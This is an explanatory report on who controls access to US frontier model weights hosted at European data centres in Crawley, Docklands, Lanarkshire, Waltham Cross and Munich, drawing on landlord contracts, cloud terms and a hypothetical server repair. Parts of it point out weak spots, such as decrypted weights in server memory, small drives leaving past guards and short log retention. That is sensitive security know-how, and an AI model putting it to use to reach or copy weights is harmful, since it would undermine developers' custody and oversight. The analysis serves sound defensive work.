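# Who controls access to US frontier AI models hosted in European data centres outside the Stargate projects

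## Model weights, data centres and the five layers of access

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. The best known come from US developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which keep them closed, so customers send questions over the internet and get answers back but never receive the model itself. The models run in data centres, which are buildings full of specialised chips with the power and cooling to run them. Some of these data centres are in Europe, and the American company with chips inside often rents the space from someone else.

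Custody of a model, meaning who can actually reach the machines that hold it and who decides who else may, differs considerably between three European arrangements. CoreWeave, a US company that rents out computing power for AI, has taken space in other companies' buildings in England and Scotland. Google has its own data centre at Waltham Cross, just north of London. Deutsche Telekom runs an AI data centre in Munich that it set up with the US chip maker Nvidia and Polarise, a German data-centre firm. The comparison excludes the Stargate-branded projects in Britain and Norway, which are named after OpenAI's data-centre programme.

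### What model weights are

A language model is essentially a very long list of numbers. Training starts with nearly random numbers and adjusts them repeatedly until the model predicts its training text well. The finished numbers are the model weights. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the US research organisation RAND, uses the term for all the parameters that a model learns in training. OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (2024) describes weights as sequences of numbers in a file or series of files.

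Anyone with a copy of those files, suitable chips and some software can run the model. They don't need the training data, months of computing or the developer's permission. The developer also can't monitor the use of an unauthorised copy or stop it by banning accounts. The files are not very large by data centre standards. A model with 100 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 200 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Frontier models are probably several times bigger, though their developers rarely publish the figure.

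*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) contrasts weights with the know-how that goes into making them. Know-how spreads through documents, conversations and people's heads, so nobody can lock it in one place. Weights, however, are a discrete digital object that a company can keep on secured servers, so it makes sense to ask which machines hold them and who can access those machines.

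A developer cannot simply keep model weights offline. OpenAI contrasts them with the keys to a cryptocurrency fortune, which can be stored on a device with no internet connection, whereas almost all the value of weights comes from using them online. When a user types a question, the service sends it to a server whose chips turn it into numbers, combine these with the weights and produce the answer a fragment at a time. Each fragment takes another pass through the weights, so they have to stay in the memory of those chips, or of chips wired closely to them, for as long as the service runs. The weights may arrive as an encrypted file, but software on the server has to decrypt and load it before anyone can use them, which is why OpenAI describes weights as "merely files that must be decrypted and deployed".

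A developer who wants a model to run in Britain has to put a working copy of its weights on machines there. Confidential computing, which uses hardware to keep data encrypted or isolated while a chip processes it, may hide that copy from the people who run the server, but the copy is still there. A user in London may well get answers from servers in Virginia, so a model being on sale in a country does not prove that its weights are there.

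### The companies around a running model

Five kinds of party can be involved in running a model at a site. One is the landlord, which owns or runs the building and supplies space, power, cooling and guards. In colocation, a tenant rents space in a landlord's data centre for its own machines. CoreWeave often does this. Its first two British deployments are in a Digital Realty facility in Crawley and a Global Switch facility in London's Docklands, according to the trade outlet Data Center Dynamics. The Scottish National Investment Bank says CoreWeave has a 15-year lease on the full capacity of two data centres in Lanarkshire belonging to the Scottish firm DataVita. Telecompaper's *CoreWeave expands AI cloud capacity in Sweden with Conapto deal* describes another colocation agreement, for two campuses in Stockholm.

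A company that rents data-centre space gives up some control over it. In the filing for its 2025 share sale, quoted by the property news outlet Bisnow, CoreWeave warned investors that it does not control how its data centres operate because it leases or licenses the space. It relies on contracts instead. In its annual filing, CoreWeave (2026) tells investors that it requires colocation providers to comply, for the whole term, with SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 27001, two common frameworks for assessing a company's information security. Certification gives some assurance that the landlord has sound procedures, but it does not show who opened a particular cage on a given day.

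Landlords commonly sell a further service called remote hands, in which their staff work on the tenant's equipment on the tenant's instructions, for example by reseating a cable, pressing a power button or swapping a drive. This is useful when something fails at night, because the tenant's own engineers may be hours away, but it also gives people who don't work for the tenant physical access to the machines.

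The cloud operator runs the servers and rents computing power to customers. CoreWeave does this in the British data halls it rents, and T-Systems, Deutsche Telekom's IT subsidiary, does it in Munich. CoreWeave's *2025 Annual Report* reports 43 data centres and says nine of the ten leading model providers use its cloud. These figures cover the whole company and don't show which provider uses which building.

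Nvidia supplies the chips at most of these sites and writes the low-level software that runs on them. It does not need staff on site once the chips are installed, so its role in custody is indirect. That role matters mostly for attestation, in which a chip issues a signed statement of which hardware and software are running, because the statement can only be as trustworthy as Nvidia's design.

The model developer trains the model, owns the weights and decides whether a copy goes to a site. In a statement on its partnerships with foreign governments, OpenAI promises to evaluate the risks before each deployment of a new model and accepts that some advanced models may be unsuitable for certain environments. It also promises that nobody will gain access to its models without its direct approval. That promise covers whom OpenAI will authorise, but whether a technician or an administrator could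 gain access without authorisation depends on how the site works.

The last layer is the end customer, such as a bank, a hospital or a single programmer, who sends data in and gets text out, and ordinarily has no access to the weights or the machines. A cloud operator's customer, however, may be the model developer, which rents the servers and sells answers to its own customers. One company may also fill several of these roles at once, as Google does when it runs its own models in its own data centre.

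### The five layers of access

Being able to "get at" a machine can mean several things. A guard who can walk up to a server and an administrator who can log into it from another continent both have access in some sense, but they can do very different things with it. It helps to separate five layers:

1. Entry to the building. The guard at the gate has this.
2. Entry to the hall or cage, that is, the locked room or fenced area where the racks of servers stand. A hall technician who checks the cooling has this.
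3. Hands on the hardware. A repair engineer who opens a server to replace a failed part has this.
4. Administration of the servers: logging in, installing software, copying files. A server administrator has this, often from another city or country.
5. Control of the keys and the running model. A key holder has this, and can release the key that decrypts the weights or decide who may start, change or stop the model.

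Entry to the building or the hall does not by itself give anyone a copy of the weights. A guard can let somebody else in, and a technician in the hall can pull out a plug, which stops the model without revealing anything about it. Access to the hardware itself is more serious, because an engineer who removes a drive takes whatever data is on it. Whether that data is a usable copy of a frontier model depends on encryption and on who has the key.

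Server administration is probably the most important layer in practice. On an ordinary server, an administrator with full rights can copy files from storage and read the machine's memory, including decrypted weights, without entering the building. An intruder therefore doesn't have to breach the layers in order. Someone in Seattle may have complete control of a server in Docklands but no badge to enter the building, while someone with a badge may be unable to log in. Strong physical security is therefore little evidence that the logins are secure, and vice versa.

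OpenAI lists similar concerns. It wants systems that keep model weights out of reach of unauthorised cloud engineers and data-centre technicians, and of outsiders who corrupt those staff or misuse their credentials. For the building, it expects round-the-clock monitoring, a ban on carrying data-bearing devices in or out, and rules that require two people to be present. Maginative's *OpenAI Shares Insights on How It's Securing AI Research Infrastructure* describes the software controls on OpenAI's research clusters: staff get narrow access for a limited time, changes to the infrastructure need approval from more than one person, and credentials sit in a key management service. Both accounts date from 2024. They show what a careful developer would want at each layer, but they concern OpenAI's aims and its own research systems, and are not evidence of what a landlord or cloud operator does at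 any European site.

### Why the owner's name is not enough

Knowing who owns a data centre does not show who has custody of the models it hosts. In Munich, the asset manager Commerz Real and the property investor Hines have let a building to the data-centre firm Polarise for 13 years, and the telecoms group T-Systems is the main user of the first stage, according to Commerz Real's *Bavaria’s first AI factory opens in Tucherpark* (2026). Polarise runs the site and T-Systems sells the computing, and owning the building does not give Commerz Real a login to the servers.

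Identifying the "operator" is not much more helpful, because the companies use the word for different things. Commerz Real calls Polarise the operator. Kühn, in *Germany's first AI factory for industry officially goes into operation in Munich*, writes on Deutsche Telekom's behalf that Telekom operates the facility. According to heise online's *Telekom data center to boost German AI performance by half*, Polarise installs and operates the hardware, but Polarise (2025) describes its own responsibility as the specialised infrastructure up to the rack, the metal frame that holds the servers. These accounts may all be true if each writer means a different layer, but they leave unclear whose employee opens a broken server, which matters for the security of the weights.

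Control is divided differently when the server operator rents its data hall. At Crawley, Digital Realty has the building and CoreWeave has the servers. A model developer that rented those servers could try to keep the encryption keys to itself. Three companies would then separately control the building, the servers and access to the model. Digital Realty could shut down the site but could not read the model's weights.

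### The sites

The table below shows which companies are at each site. The dates and chips for Crawley and Docklands come from CoreWeave (2025). Lanarkshire is the least settled entry. In the UK Government's *Lanarkshire AI Growth Zone secures £300 million investment*, published on 18 August 2026, DataVita's managing director expects the first facility to be complete within the year. The chips were still to come, and the release does not name them. Google's *Our new Waltham Cross data center* (2025) does not name any chips either. Munich is already expanding. Bernhard's *Ausverkauft* reported in November 2026 that Telekom would add Nvidia's newer B300 chips to the B200s there, but had not disclosed how many or when they would arrive.

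The chips are a guide to what a site could run. They do not place any particular model there.

| Place | Opening | Landlord | Cloud operator | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crawley, England | October 2024 | Digital Realty | CoreWeave | Nvidia H200 |
| London Docklands, England | December 2024 | Global Switch | CoreWeave | Nvidia H200 |
| Lanarkshire, Scotland (two data centres, DV1 and DV3) | First facility due in 2026 | DataVita | CoreWeave | Not named as of August 2026 |
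| Waltham Cross, England | September 2025 | Google | Google | Not named at opening |
| Munich, Germany (Tucherpark) | February 2026 | Polarise, on a lease from Commerz Real and Hines | Deutsche Telekom, through T-Systems | Nvidia B200 and RTX PRO; B300 on order |

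## Finding out whether a US frontier model runs at a site

Showing that a particular model runs in a particular building takes evidence from the model developer or the cloud operator, and neither has much reason to publish it. A developer may not want thieves to know where its weights are, and a cloud operator usually needs customers' consent before naming them. Outsiders have to rely on press releases, product documents and occasional interviews, which vary a lot in how much they prove.

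### Ranking the evidence

It makes sense to look for the strongest evidence first and settle for weaker kinds only when it is missing. In descending order:

1. A statement by the developer that names the site. The developer knows where it has sent copies of its weights, so this settles the matter unless the statement is out of date.
2. A statement by the cloud operator that names both the developer and the site. The operator knows who rents its servers. It may not know which model the tenant has loaded, and the tenant could be using the machines for training or experiments.
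3. Product documents that promise processing in a cloud region. Banks and public bodies rely on these promises to meet their legal duties, so a company takes a real risk if it gets them wrong. The documents usually name the exact model, but the location is only as precise as the region.
4. Inference from chips and customer lists. This gives an idea of what could run at a site and who might run it.

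The place and date given in a statement matter as much as who made it. A developer's statement that names only a continent doesn't show that a model runs at a particular site, and a plan for next year doesn't show that it runs there today. Model line-ups also change quickly, so a list from the spring may well be wrong by the autumn. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise release notes* (2026), which cover the company's AI app for workplaces, record that on 20 October Google dropped Gemini 2.5 Pro from in-country use in Canada and Japan and moved those users to Gemini 3.5 Flash.

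The chips at a site are weak evidence of whether a US frontier model runs there, because they can run many other things. Nvidia's H200, the chip at Crawley and Docklands, has 141 gigabytes of memory, and a standard server contains eight H200s, for a total of about 1,130 gigabytes. That is enough to hold a model of 500 billion parameters at two bytes each, with some memory left to run it, and an operator can split a larger model across several servers. These machines could probably run a frontier model, but they could equally well run a drug company's simulations or an open model that anyone can download.

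### CoreWeave's British sites

CoreWeave named the landlords and the chips, but no customer, when it announced that the Crawley and Docklands data centres were running. The landlords didn't name a customer either. Séamus Dunne of Digital Realty called Crawley one of the largest H200 deployments on the continent, and Ashley Muldoon of Global Switch referred only to "CoreWeave's customers".

The Lanarkshire announcements, including the National Wealth Fund's *DataVita secures £300 million for data centre rollout* (2026), also do not identify anyone who will rent the servers from CoreWeave. CoreWeave might fill the halls with one large developer or with dozens of small firms. I-Connect007's *CoreWeave Posts £1.5 Billion Commitment to Power UK AI Innovation and Growth*, a repost of a CoreWeave release from September 2025, names Nvidia's Grace Blackwell as the intended chip type, but the UK Government's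 release of August 2026 does not repeat the name.

No tenant has been named, and CoreWeave's customer list doesn't show whether a leading model provider uses its capacity in Britain. CoreWeave counts nine of the ten leading providers as users of its cloud, but a provider can be on that list without using a British site. In April 2026 CoreWeave (2026) announced a multi-year agreement with Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, and counted it as the ninth provider in the same press release, although the computing capacity was due to come online only later in the year. The release did not mention a site. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Will Use CoreWeave’s AI Capacity to Power Claude* (2026) reports that CoreWeave's chief executive, Michael Intrator, said the same day that the capacity would be at data centres in the US.

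So at least one of the nine, Anthropic, joined the list without any known use of a European building. Its contract was for American capacity, so its place on the customer list does not show that Claude runs in Crawley. Intrator's remark does not rule out Britain permanently, since CoreWeave described a phased roll-out that could expand over time. But at present the Anthropic deal is no evidence that Claude runs at a British site, and if anything it counts slightly against that.

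OpenAI, Meta and Google are the other obvious candidates, but no announcement by CoreWeave, its landlords or the National Wealth Fund links any of their workloads to Crawley, Docklands or Lanarkshire. This is only weak evidence that their models don't run there, because a developer could rent servers at Crawley for years without either party mentioning it in public. A better source would be the lists of subprocessors that developers publish for their business customers, which show the outside companies that handle customer data and often the country. An entry for CoreWeave in the United Kingdom would be much stronger evidence than anything in a press release about chips, although it would not show whether the site was Crawley or Docklands.

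### Claude in Europe, somewhere

Anthropic's agreement with Amazon, also from April 2026, shows how little a developer's own statement may reveal. Anthropic secured up to 5 gigawatts of capacity for training and running Claude, and told customers that the deal "includes expansion of inference in Asia and Europe". Inference means running a finished model to answer requests, so Anthropic has committed to putting working copies of the weights on European machines. "Expansion" suggests that some were already there.

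Anthropic is the most authoritative source on where Claude runs, but it did not name a country or building, or give Europe's share of the 5 gigawatts. Its statement therefore confirms hosting only at the level of continents. It has no bearing on the sites compared here, since Amazon is neither the landlord nor the cloud operator at any of them. The list of regions for Amazon Bedrock, the service through which Amazon's customers use Claude, would narrow the location to a region such as Frankfurt or London, but probably no further.

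### What Google promises about its London region

Google publishes more than CoreWeave does, because it sells processing in particular places as a product feature. A customer's software sends each request to an endpoint, which is a web address for a model, and the choice of endpoint determines where Google may do the work. In its terms as of October 2026, Google Cloud offers three types:

- A global endpoint, where Google may process the request at any of its cloud locations in the world.
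- A multi-region endpoint, where processing stays within a large area such as the United States or the European Union.
- A locational endpoint, which carries the name of a region, such as europe-west2 for London. Processing stays within the country or wider jurisdiction that the region belongs to.

Sending a request to a named Google Cloud region does not guarantee that it will be processed there. In May 2026 Google Cloud still stated on its *Data residency* page that processing took place "within the specific region or multi-region" of the request. By October it promised only that processing would stay in the surrounding jurisdiction, giving the example of a request to us-central1, in Iowa, staying in the United States. For London, this means only that processing stays in the UK. Elsewhere in Europe, the promise depends on the model. Google processes requests to some models within France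 or Germany, but requests to others anywhere in the EU, so a request sent to Frankfurt may be processed in another country.

Google commits to UK processing for at least two Gemini models. Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.5 Flash* page lists London and Frankfurt for machine-learning processing of that model, which Google released in May 2026. The page lists London for provisioned throughput, meaning capacity that a customer reserves in advance, but standard pay-as-you-go is available only through the global, US and EU endpoints, so a small British firm paying by use does not get the UK commitment. On 14 October 2026, Google Cloud made the newer Gemini 3.8 Flash available in the Gemini Enterprise app with storage and processing in the UK.

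Flash models are the faster and cheaper part of Google's range. Whether they count as frontier models depends partly on the definition. Google describes 3.5 Flash as close to its larger Pro models in ability, and the weights are closed and presumably worth stealing. Google Cloud offers Gemini 4 Argon, the newest Gemini model in the release notes, only through the global, US and EU locations, with no UK option.

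The same goes for Anthropic's Claude models, which Google sells alongside its own. In October 2026, Google added Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 to the Gemini Enterprise app for global, US and EU use. For its developer tools, Google Cloud expressly rules out in-country processing for other companies' models. Consistent with this, Anthropic's *Claude Models on Google Cloud (Google managed)* states that endpoints tied to a single region serve only Claude Sonnet 4.6 and earlier models. Even those older models do not seem to have a London endpoint. Google Cloud's table of Claude endpoints listed only two European regions, the Netherlands and Belgium, in both March and October 2026. A British bank that uses Claude through Google can therefore require processing in the EU, but apparently not in the UK.

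All of this concerns what a customer can insist on, not where copies of the weights are. Google can run a model in London without promising anyone that it will. Global Claude traffic may move to Belgium when one American region is short of capacity, according to Google Cloud's guide to the service, and the customer may not notice. The missing UK option for Gemini 4 Argon is therefore only modest evidence that the model is not in Britain, where Google could be using it for its own products.

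A model's presence in an app's menu doesn't show that it runs in the country the app is set up for. According to Google Cloud, from September 2026 administrators in countries without local processing could still switch on Gemini 3.8 Flash if they accepted a warning that requests would go to the global endpoint. Employees would then see the model in the menu, though its weights might be on another continent.

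### Why a region does not identify a building

If a customer has reserved capacity for Gemini 3.5 Flash in London, a working copy of the weights must be on machines somewhere in the UK. The documents don't show that those machines are at Waltham Cross.

A cloud region covers an area, and Google can spread its machines over several buildings within it. Under the October terms it could use any suitable building in the country. In October 2024 Google announced in *Data residency for machine learning processing to be made available* that customers would be able to process Gemini 1.5 Flash in the UK from the following month. Waltham Cross did not open until September 2025, so for about ten months Google must have been running a Gemini model in some other British building, and it may still be using that building.

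Google's executives have also treated the two subjects separately. TechRadar's *More sovereignty and protection* quotes Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, saying that the company already had a cloud region in the UK, was adding a large new data centre, and hosted its models in the country. These statements could all be true even if the models were not in the new data centre. In *From AI potential to agentic reality*, Costello (2026) discussed UK processing for Gemini 3.5 Flash under a public sector heading and Waltham Cross several paragraphs later under an investment heading, without connecting the two.

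Costello's post could also mislead readers about location. Costello announces that Ineffable Intelligence, a British AI company, will train its models on one of the largest clusters of a new type of Nvidia-based server on Google Cloud, but does not say where the cluster will be. Readers could easily assume it will be in Britain, because the customer, the event and a new data centre are all British. However, Google has data centres in many countries.

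The best evidence for Waltham Cross is the press release for its opening, in which Google (2025) wrote that the site would help to meet demand for "AI-powered services like Google Cloud, Workspace, Search and Maps". Google, which is the developer, operator and landlord, named the building but not a model. Workspace and Search both have Gemini features, so a Gemini model at Waltham Cross would be unsurprising. But a data centre can store emails and map images for these services while the language model runs elsewhere.

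It seems more likely than not that some version of Gemini runs at Waltham Cross. Google needs British capacity for Gemini, controls every part of the building, and presents the site as part of its investment in AI. This evidence is circumstantial, and it isn't enough to identify a particular version.

### Munich

Deutsche Telekom has been fairly open about who uses its Munich data centre. At the opening in February 2026, Kühn named Agile Robots, a Munich robotics company, and PhysicsX, which makes engineering simulations. Siemens was bringing its simulation software to the site. The largest language-model project was SOOFI, for which Leibniz University Hannover had hired Telekom to supply the computing. SOOFI's researchers aim to build an open-source model with around 100 billion parameters, focused on European languages, and to train and operate it entirely in Europe.

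By November 2026 the first stage of the data centre was full. The Bayerische Staatszeitung names Siemens and Daimler Trucks among the users, and lists training language models, robotics and simulating production processes among the uses. Perplexity, a US company that runs an AI search service, sometimes appears in lists of the site's users, but neither of these accounts includes it. Even a confirmed Perplexity contract would not show that a US frontier model runs at the site, because Perplexity offers models from several developers and could run an open model in Munich while sending other requests to OpenAI or Anthropic.

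None of the named users develops closed US frontier models, and neither account mentions such a model at the site. SOOFI is European and meant for open release. The lists are clearly incomplete, though. Telekom has given only examples of users, and existing customers took up just over a third of the capacity in February and all of it by November.

Anyone who rents a server in Munich can load a model with openly released weights, such as Meta's Llama or OpenAI's gpt-oss, without asking its developer, so American models of this type may well be running there. They do not raise the same question of custody, because anyone can download the files.

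It is unclear whether T-Systems also sells access to a closed US model running in Munich. A reader could check its catalogue of ready-made models for each model's hosting location, because a cloud operator can list a closed model and quietly pass each request to another company's servers. SAP, which supplies business and AI applications on top of the Munich infrastructure, could do the same. OpenAI for Germany, a public-sector offering that runs through SAP's Delos Cloud, is a separate project and does not put an OpenAI model in Tucherpark.

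### Why investment totals do not help

The sum of money in a data centre announcement can be a poor guide to how much AI the building can run. When Google opened its Waltham Cross data centre, it announced a figure of £5 billion, but this covered two years of spending across the UK, including research, engineering and the work of Google DeepMind, its AI laboratory. Google has not said how much of the total is for the building and its machines.

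Power figures are a better guide because every chip needs electricity, but they have problems too. Telekom is spending nearly €250 million to expand the Munich site to 20 megawatts, according to Bernhard. That capacity roughly limits the number of chips, but you can't tell from it who will rent them. Anthropic's agreement is for up to 5 gigawatts, 250 times as much, but it covers both training and inference and isn't specific to Europe. The accompanying commitment of more than $100 billion runs for ten years.

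Figures for planned power can also turn out to be wrong. Prolific North's *£8.2bn Scottish datacentre development running out of steam?* (2026) reports on a Guardian investigation, which found that a large Scottish scheme had misrepresented its plans to bring a nuclear reactor's worth of power to a rural site. An estimate of the site's computing capacity based on the headline figures would have included machines that had no electricity.

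### The evidence for each site

The ratings below are for the claim that a closed US frontier model is running at the site now. "Low" means there is little positive evidence, not that anyone has shown the model to be absent. Google's London region has its own row because the evidence for it is much better than for any single building.

| Site | Best evidence | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Crawley | Operator and landlord confirm a large H200 deployment, but name no customer | Low |
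| London Docklands | Operator and landlord confirm H200 chips, but name no customer | Low |
| Lanarkshire | CoreWeave has contracted for the full capacity; the first facility was still unfinished in August 2026 | Very low for now |
| Waltham Cross | Google names the AI-powered services that the site supports, but no model | Moderate for some version of Gemini, low for any particular version |
| Google's London region (not a single building) | Google's product documents promise UK processing for Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3.8 Flash | High for these two models somewhere in the UK; no UK promise found for Claude |
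| Munich | Telekom names industrial users and the open SOOFI project, but no closed US model | Low |

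## CoreWeave's rented halls in Crawley, London Docklands and Lanarkshire

There is no evidence yet that a closed US model is hosted at CoreWeave's three British sites, but a developer could start renting servers there at any time, so the access arrangements matter. The landlord's staff control entry and CoreWeave's staff control the logins, but it is much less clear who is allowed to handle the hardware.

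CoreWeave's contracts with Digital Realty, Global Switch and DataVita do not appear to be public. The best substitutes are CoreWeave's promises to its own customers, the landlords' descriptions of their services, Global Switch's contract with another Docklands customer, and a lease CoreWeave signed in the United States. These give a fairly good idea of what such contracts contain, though CoreWeave may have negotiated different terms in Britain.

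### What CoreWeave promises its customers

CoreWeave describes its data centres as fenced buildings with no visible signs and guards on duty at all hours. Its employees pass a biometric check to get in, and anyone who wants access needs a work reason and a manager's approval. The servers sit in locked cabinets. CoreWeave's *Security & Compliance* also requires visitors to show photo identification, pass a background check, and sign in and out. Staff must escort guests and vendors throughout. Cameras cover each cage, aisle and door, and an electronic log records who goes through the doors.

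These promises cover the whole company, and CoreWeave does not say which of the work its own staff do and which it leaves to landlords. At a rented site the guards probably work for the landlord. Applied Digital's *Form 8-K/A* (2025) includes a lease for one of CoreWeave's American data centres under which the landlord supplies the guards, keycard system and video surveillance. A schedule to the lease sets the standard for these services, but Applied Digital left the schedules out of the public copy.

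CoreWeave promises that "only authorized CoreWeave employees and personnel can touch CoreWeave infrastructure". "Personnel" could include contractors, engineers from the server's manufacturer, or a landlord's technician whom CoreWeave has authorised for one job. The safest reading is that CoreWeave decides who touches the machines, but its own employees may not do all the work on them.

CoreWeave's contracts require its landlords to meet SOC 2 and ISO 27001, and customers can ask to see CoreWeave's audit reports under a confidentiality agreement, according to its *Trust Center*. CoreWeave also employs people to check security and enforce its policy with colocation partners. Its US job advert, *Data Center Security Specialist*, lists duties that include handling access requests, revoking access, inspecting data centres and investigating incidents. The job involves up to 25% travel, possibly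 abroad. If CoreWeave has similar staff in Britain, they could discover that a landlord had been careless, but probably only afterwards.

CoreWeave divides the remaining duties in what it calls a shared responsibility model, which is a list of who has to look after what. The customer is responsible for:

- its data, including encryption and backups
- its applications
- its rules about which of its own users may do what
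- its legal obligations.

CoreWeave is responsible for the physical site, the network, the servers' operating systems and drivers, and the software that assigns work to servers. It also checks the servers' health and manages them from installation to retirement. CoreWeave's *What is a Shared Responsibility Model?* applies these responsibilities to its data centres in the United States and Europe.

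CoreWeave's list includes data-centre security, power and cooling, which it promises its customers but rents from a landlord. If a guard at Crawley let in the wrong person, a customer would presumably complain to CoreWeave, which would then complain to Digital Realty. The customer probably has no contract with Digital Realty and no say in how it picks its guards.

Customers have some control over encryption. CoreWeave already lets them supply their own keys for files in its object storage, where a developer might keep a copy of its model weights. A newer feature, Remote Key Encryption, keeps the main key in a system the customer runs, and the customer can cut off access by refusing to let CoreWeave derive a working key from it. CoreWeave planned to offer this feature to a limited group of customers in the last quarter of 2026.

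This helps protect stored files but does much less for a running model, whose decrypted weights normally sit in the memory of a server that CoreWeave administers. In its main service, CoreWeave assigns each server to one customer at a time, which keeps customers from accessing each other's data but doesn't prevent CoreWeave from accessing it. CoreWeave tells customers that its employees "can only access customer data as needed for critical operations", so at least some employees can access it in some circumstances, whereas the landlord can do its job without a login.

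### Who can enter the building and the hall

Docklands has the best documented landlord of the three. Global Switch's *Security* lists vetting of staff and contractors, guards at all hours, recorded video, and mantraps, which are small lobbies where one door has to close before the next one opens. All its sites hold ISO 27001 certificates. An undated Global Switch brochure mentions mandatory proof of identity and card readers on the doors to customers' areas. (Global Switch's Chinese ownership is a separate matter.)

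Most data-centre landlords publish about this much, and little of it covers when the landlord itself may enter. Global Switch's *Colocation Agreement* with the Department for Environment, Food and Rural Affairs (Defra), which the British government published with the prices blacked out, reveals much more. It gave Defra space for eight racks at Global Switch House in Docklands for three years from December 2022. CoreWeave may be in a different building on the campus, and it has probably obtained better terms because its deployment is far larger. But the contract looks like a standard form, and it shows the terms Global Switch seeks when a customer doesn't negotiate very hard.

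Under the Defra contract, Global Switch may:

- refuse entry to the customer's staff or contractors, or remove them, if it reasonably thinks they endanger the building's security
- enter the customer's rack space on reasonable notice to inspect or repair it, and without notice in an emergency
- enter freely for as long as a serious fault in its own services lasts
- require the customer's equipment to move to another part of the building, after notice and at Global Switch's expense
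- keep hold of the equipment while the customer owes it money
- remove and sell equipment that the customer leaves behind after the contract ends.

The right to refuse entry means the customer cannot send whomever it likes to its own servers. If CoreWeave's contract has a similar clause, an engineer with full administrative rights over every machine in the hall could still be refused entry.

Emergency entry is reasonable, because a water leak may need fixing before a manager in New Jersey can approve a visit. But the contract allows entry for purposes concerning the space, the pipes, the cables and the building. A technician who enters the rack space to fix a cooling duct does not have permission to open a server. Stealing a drive would break the rules, but the technician would be close enough to the servers to attempt it.

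CoreWeave is unlikely to abandon a hall full of expensive chips. But under the clauses on debts and abandoned equipment, a landlord could lawfully hold, and even sell, drives that contain a customer's data, so it is very important that the data is encrypted.

Global Switch also had Defra acknowledge that the landlord is "not aware of the processing that the Equipment engages in". The customer has to give Global Switch a full inventory of the machines, so the landlord knows which machines are in the racks but not what they run. A landlord may therefore be unable to say whether a US model is in its building, even if it is willing to answer.

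The contract requires Global Switch to store door logs and video for at least one week. If a drive went missing and nobody noticed for a fortnight, the landlord could have deleted the evidence without breaching the contract. CoreWeave's own door log might fill the gap, but the company's security pages do not give a retention period. Global Switch's *Customer Services Handbook* (2024) for its Amsterdam data centre, in a copy posted online by a third party, gives a typical period of 31 days for video. Practice in London may well be better than the contract's minimum.

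There is less evidence about Crawley. Digital Realty's campus there has two units, and the company's *Environmental Management System Summary* (2024) includes ISO 27001 in the management system that covers the site. A list of Digital Realty training forms from 2013 to 2015, filed for a different British site, includes key control and master keys. Some staff at that site therefore probably had keys that opened many doors, which would be normal for a landlord. It is unclear how long Digital Realty keeps entry logs at Crawley, or when its staff may enter CoreWeave's space without asking. Both points are also unclear for DataVita in Lanarkshire.

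### What remote hands can do

CoreWeave might use its landlords' remote hands service or rely entirely on its own technicians. Digital Realty offers this service worldwide, 24 hours a day, and lists it on its British website. It presents the service as a way for customers to avoid the cost of sending their own team.

"Hands" work can go well beyond plugging in cables. In Amsterdam, Global Switch technicians will restart a server, swap removable storage media, replace components, troubleshoot problems and type commands on a console. Typing commands is close to server administration, and how much a technician can do that way depends on whether the console requires a password and who supplies it. A careful cloud operator would not give administrator passwords to its landlord's technicians, but the decision is CoreWeave's, and the company has not published its rule.

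A request for on-site support may also authorise the landlord's technicians to access CoreWeave's equipment. Equinix's *Best Practices for Data Center Risk Mitigation in 2023* (2023) describes such a policy at Equinix, a large rival landlord. Customers decide who may reach their equipment, but a request for on-site support automatically authorises Equinix's own technicians. If Digital Realty or Global Switch works the same way, a single CoreWeave employee could make a landlord's technician "authorized personnel" by submitting a support request. CoreWeave would then be keeping its promise even while another company's employee handled the drive.

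The table compares the three landlords' public positions. CoreWeave promises round-the-clock guards at all its data centres, including those it rents from these landlords.

| | Crawley (Digital Realty) | Docklands (Global Switch) | Lanarkshire (DataVita) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landlord's guards | Details unclear | On site at all hours | Details unclear |
| Entry logs | Retention unclear | At least one week in the Defra contract | Unclear |
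| Emergency entry | Unclear | Without notice in the Defra contract | Unclear |
| Remote hands | At all hours | At all hours in Amsterdam; probably similar in London | Unclear |

### One failed server, from alarm to repair

Suppose one of the eight chips in a CoreWeave server in Docklands starts producing memory errors at two in the morning, while the server is running a developer's model. The steps below are hypothetical, and CoreWeave's actual procedure may differ.

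1. **The alarm.** CoreWeave's monitoring software flags the server, and an engineer logs in to look at the error. The engineer may be in another country. Nobody has to enter the building.
2. **Moving the work.** CoreWeave takes the server out of service and the model starts up on a spare. The spare needs its own working copy of the weights. If the developer controls the key, the developer's system has to release it to the new machine.
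3. **The quick fix.** Somebody has to cut the power completely or reseat a part. If CoreWeave has a technician on site, that person needs to get into the hall and the cabinet. Otherwise CoreWeave asks the landlord for remote hands, and has to let the landlord's technician into the cabinet instead.
4. **The spare part.** The quick fix fails, so CoreWeave orders a replacement. A courier brings it, and the landlord's guards have to let the van into the loading bay. The courier needs to go no further.
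5. **The repair.** A CoreWeave technician or an engineer from the server's manufacturer opens the machine. The landlord has to admit this person to the building and CoreWeave has to approve access to the hardware. An outside engineer also needs an escort.
6. **The old part leaves.** Someone carries the faulty component out past the guards, or a courier collects it for return to the manufacturer.
7. **Back to work.** CoreWeave tests the server remotely and puts it back in service. The developer's software can load the weights again, which may take another release of the key.

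A single repair could involve staff from the landlord, CoreWeave, a courier firm and a manufacturer. The model developer owns the weights, but its employees never enter the building.

The weights are probably most exposed at the start of a repair, when an engineer logs into a machine that still has decrypted weights in its memory. A technician handles the hardware later, after CoreWeave has taken the server out of service. The chips' memory loses its contents when the power is off, so a faulty chip returned to a factory should not contain a model.

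Drives are different because they keep their contents without power. A server may well store a local copy of the weights on its drives so the model can restart quickly. If CoreWeave returned an unencrypted drive to its manufacturer, any weights on it would go too. The usual precaution is to wipe or destroy failed drives on site. CoreWeave promises on its two security pages to shred paper documents on site, but makes no similar promise there about drives. It very likely has a rule for them, since the frameworks it follows normally call for one, and a developer would be wise to ask what it is.

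The landlord's exit checks may do little to stop someone from taking a drive. The Defra contract requires a system for registering goods that leave the building. In Amsterdam, however, Global Switch requires authorisation only for removing equipment that weighs more than 5 kilograms. A complete eight-chip server weighs over 100 kilograms and would be hard to smuggle out, but a drive weighs a few hundred grams at most and fits in a pocket. Guards in Amsterdam may search bags at random where local rules allow it, though relying on these searches would be risky for a cloud operator.

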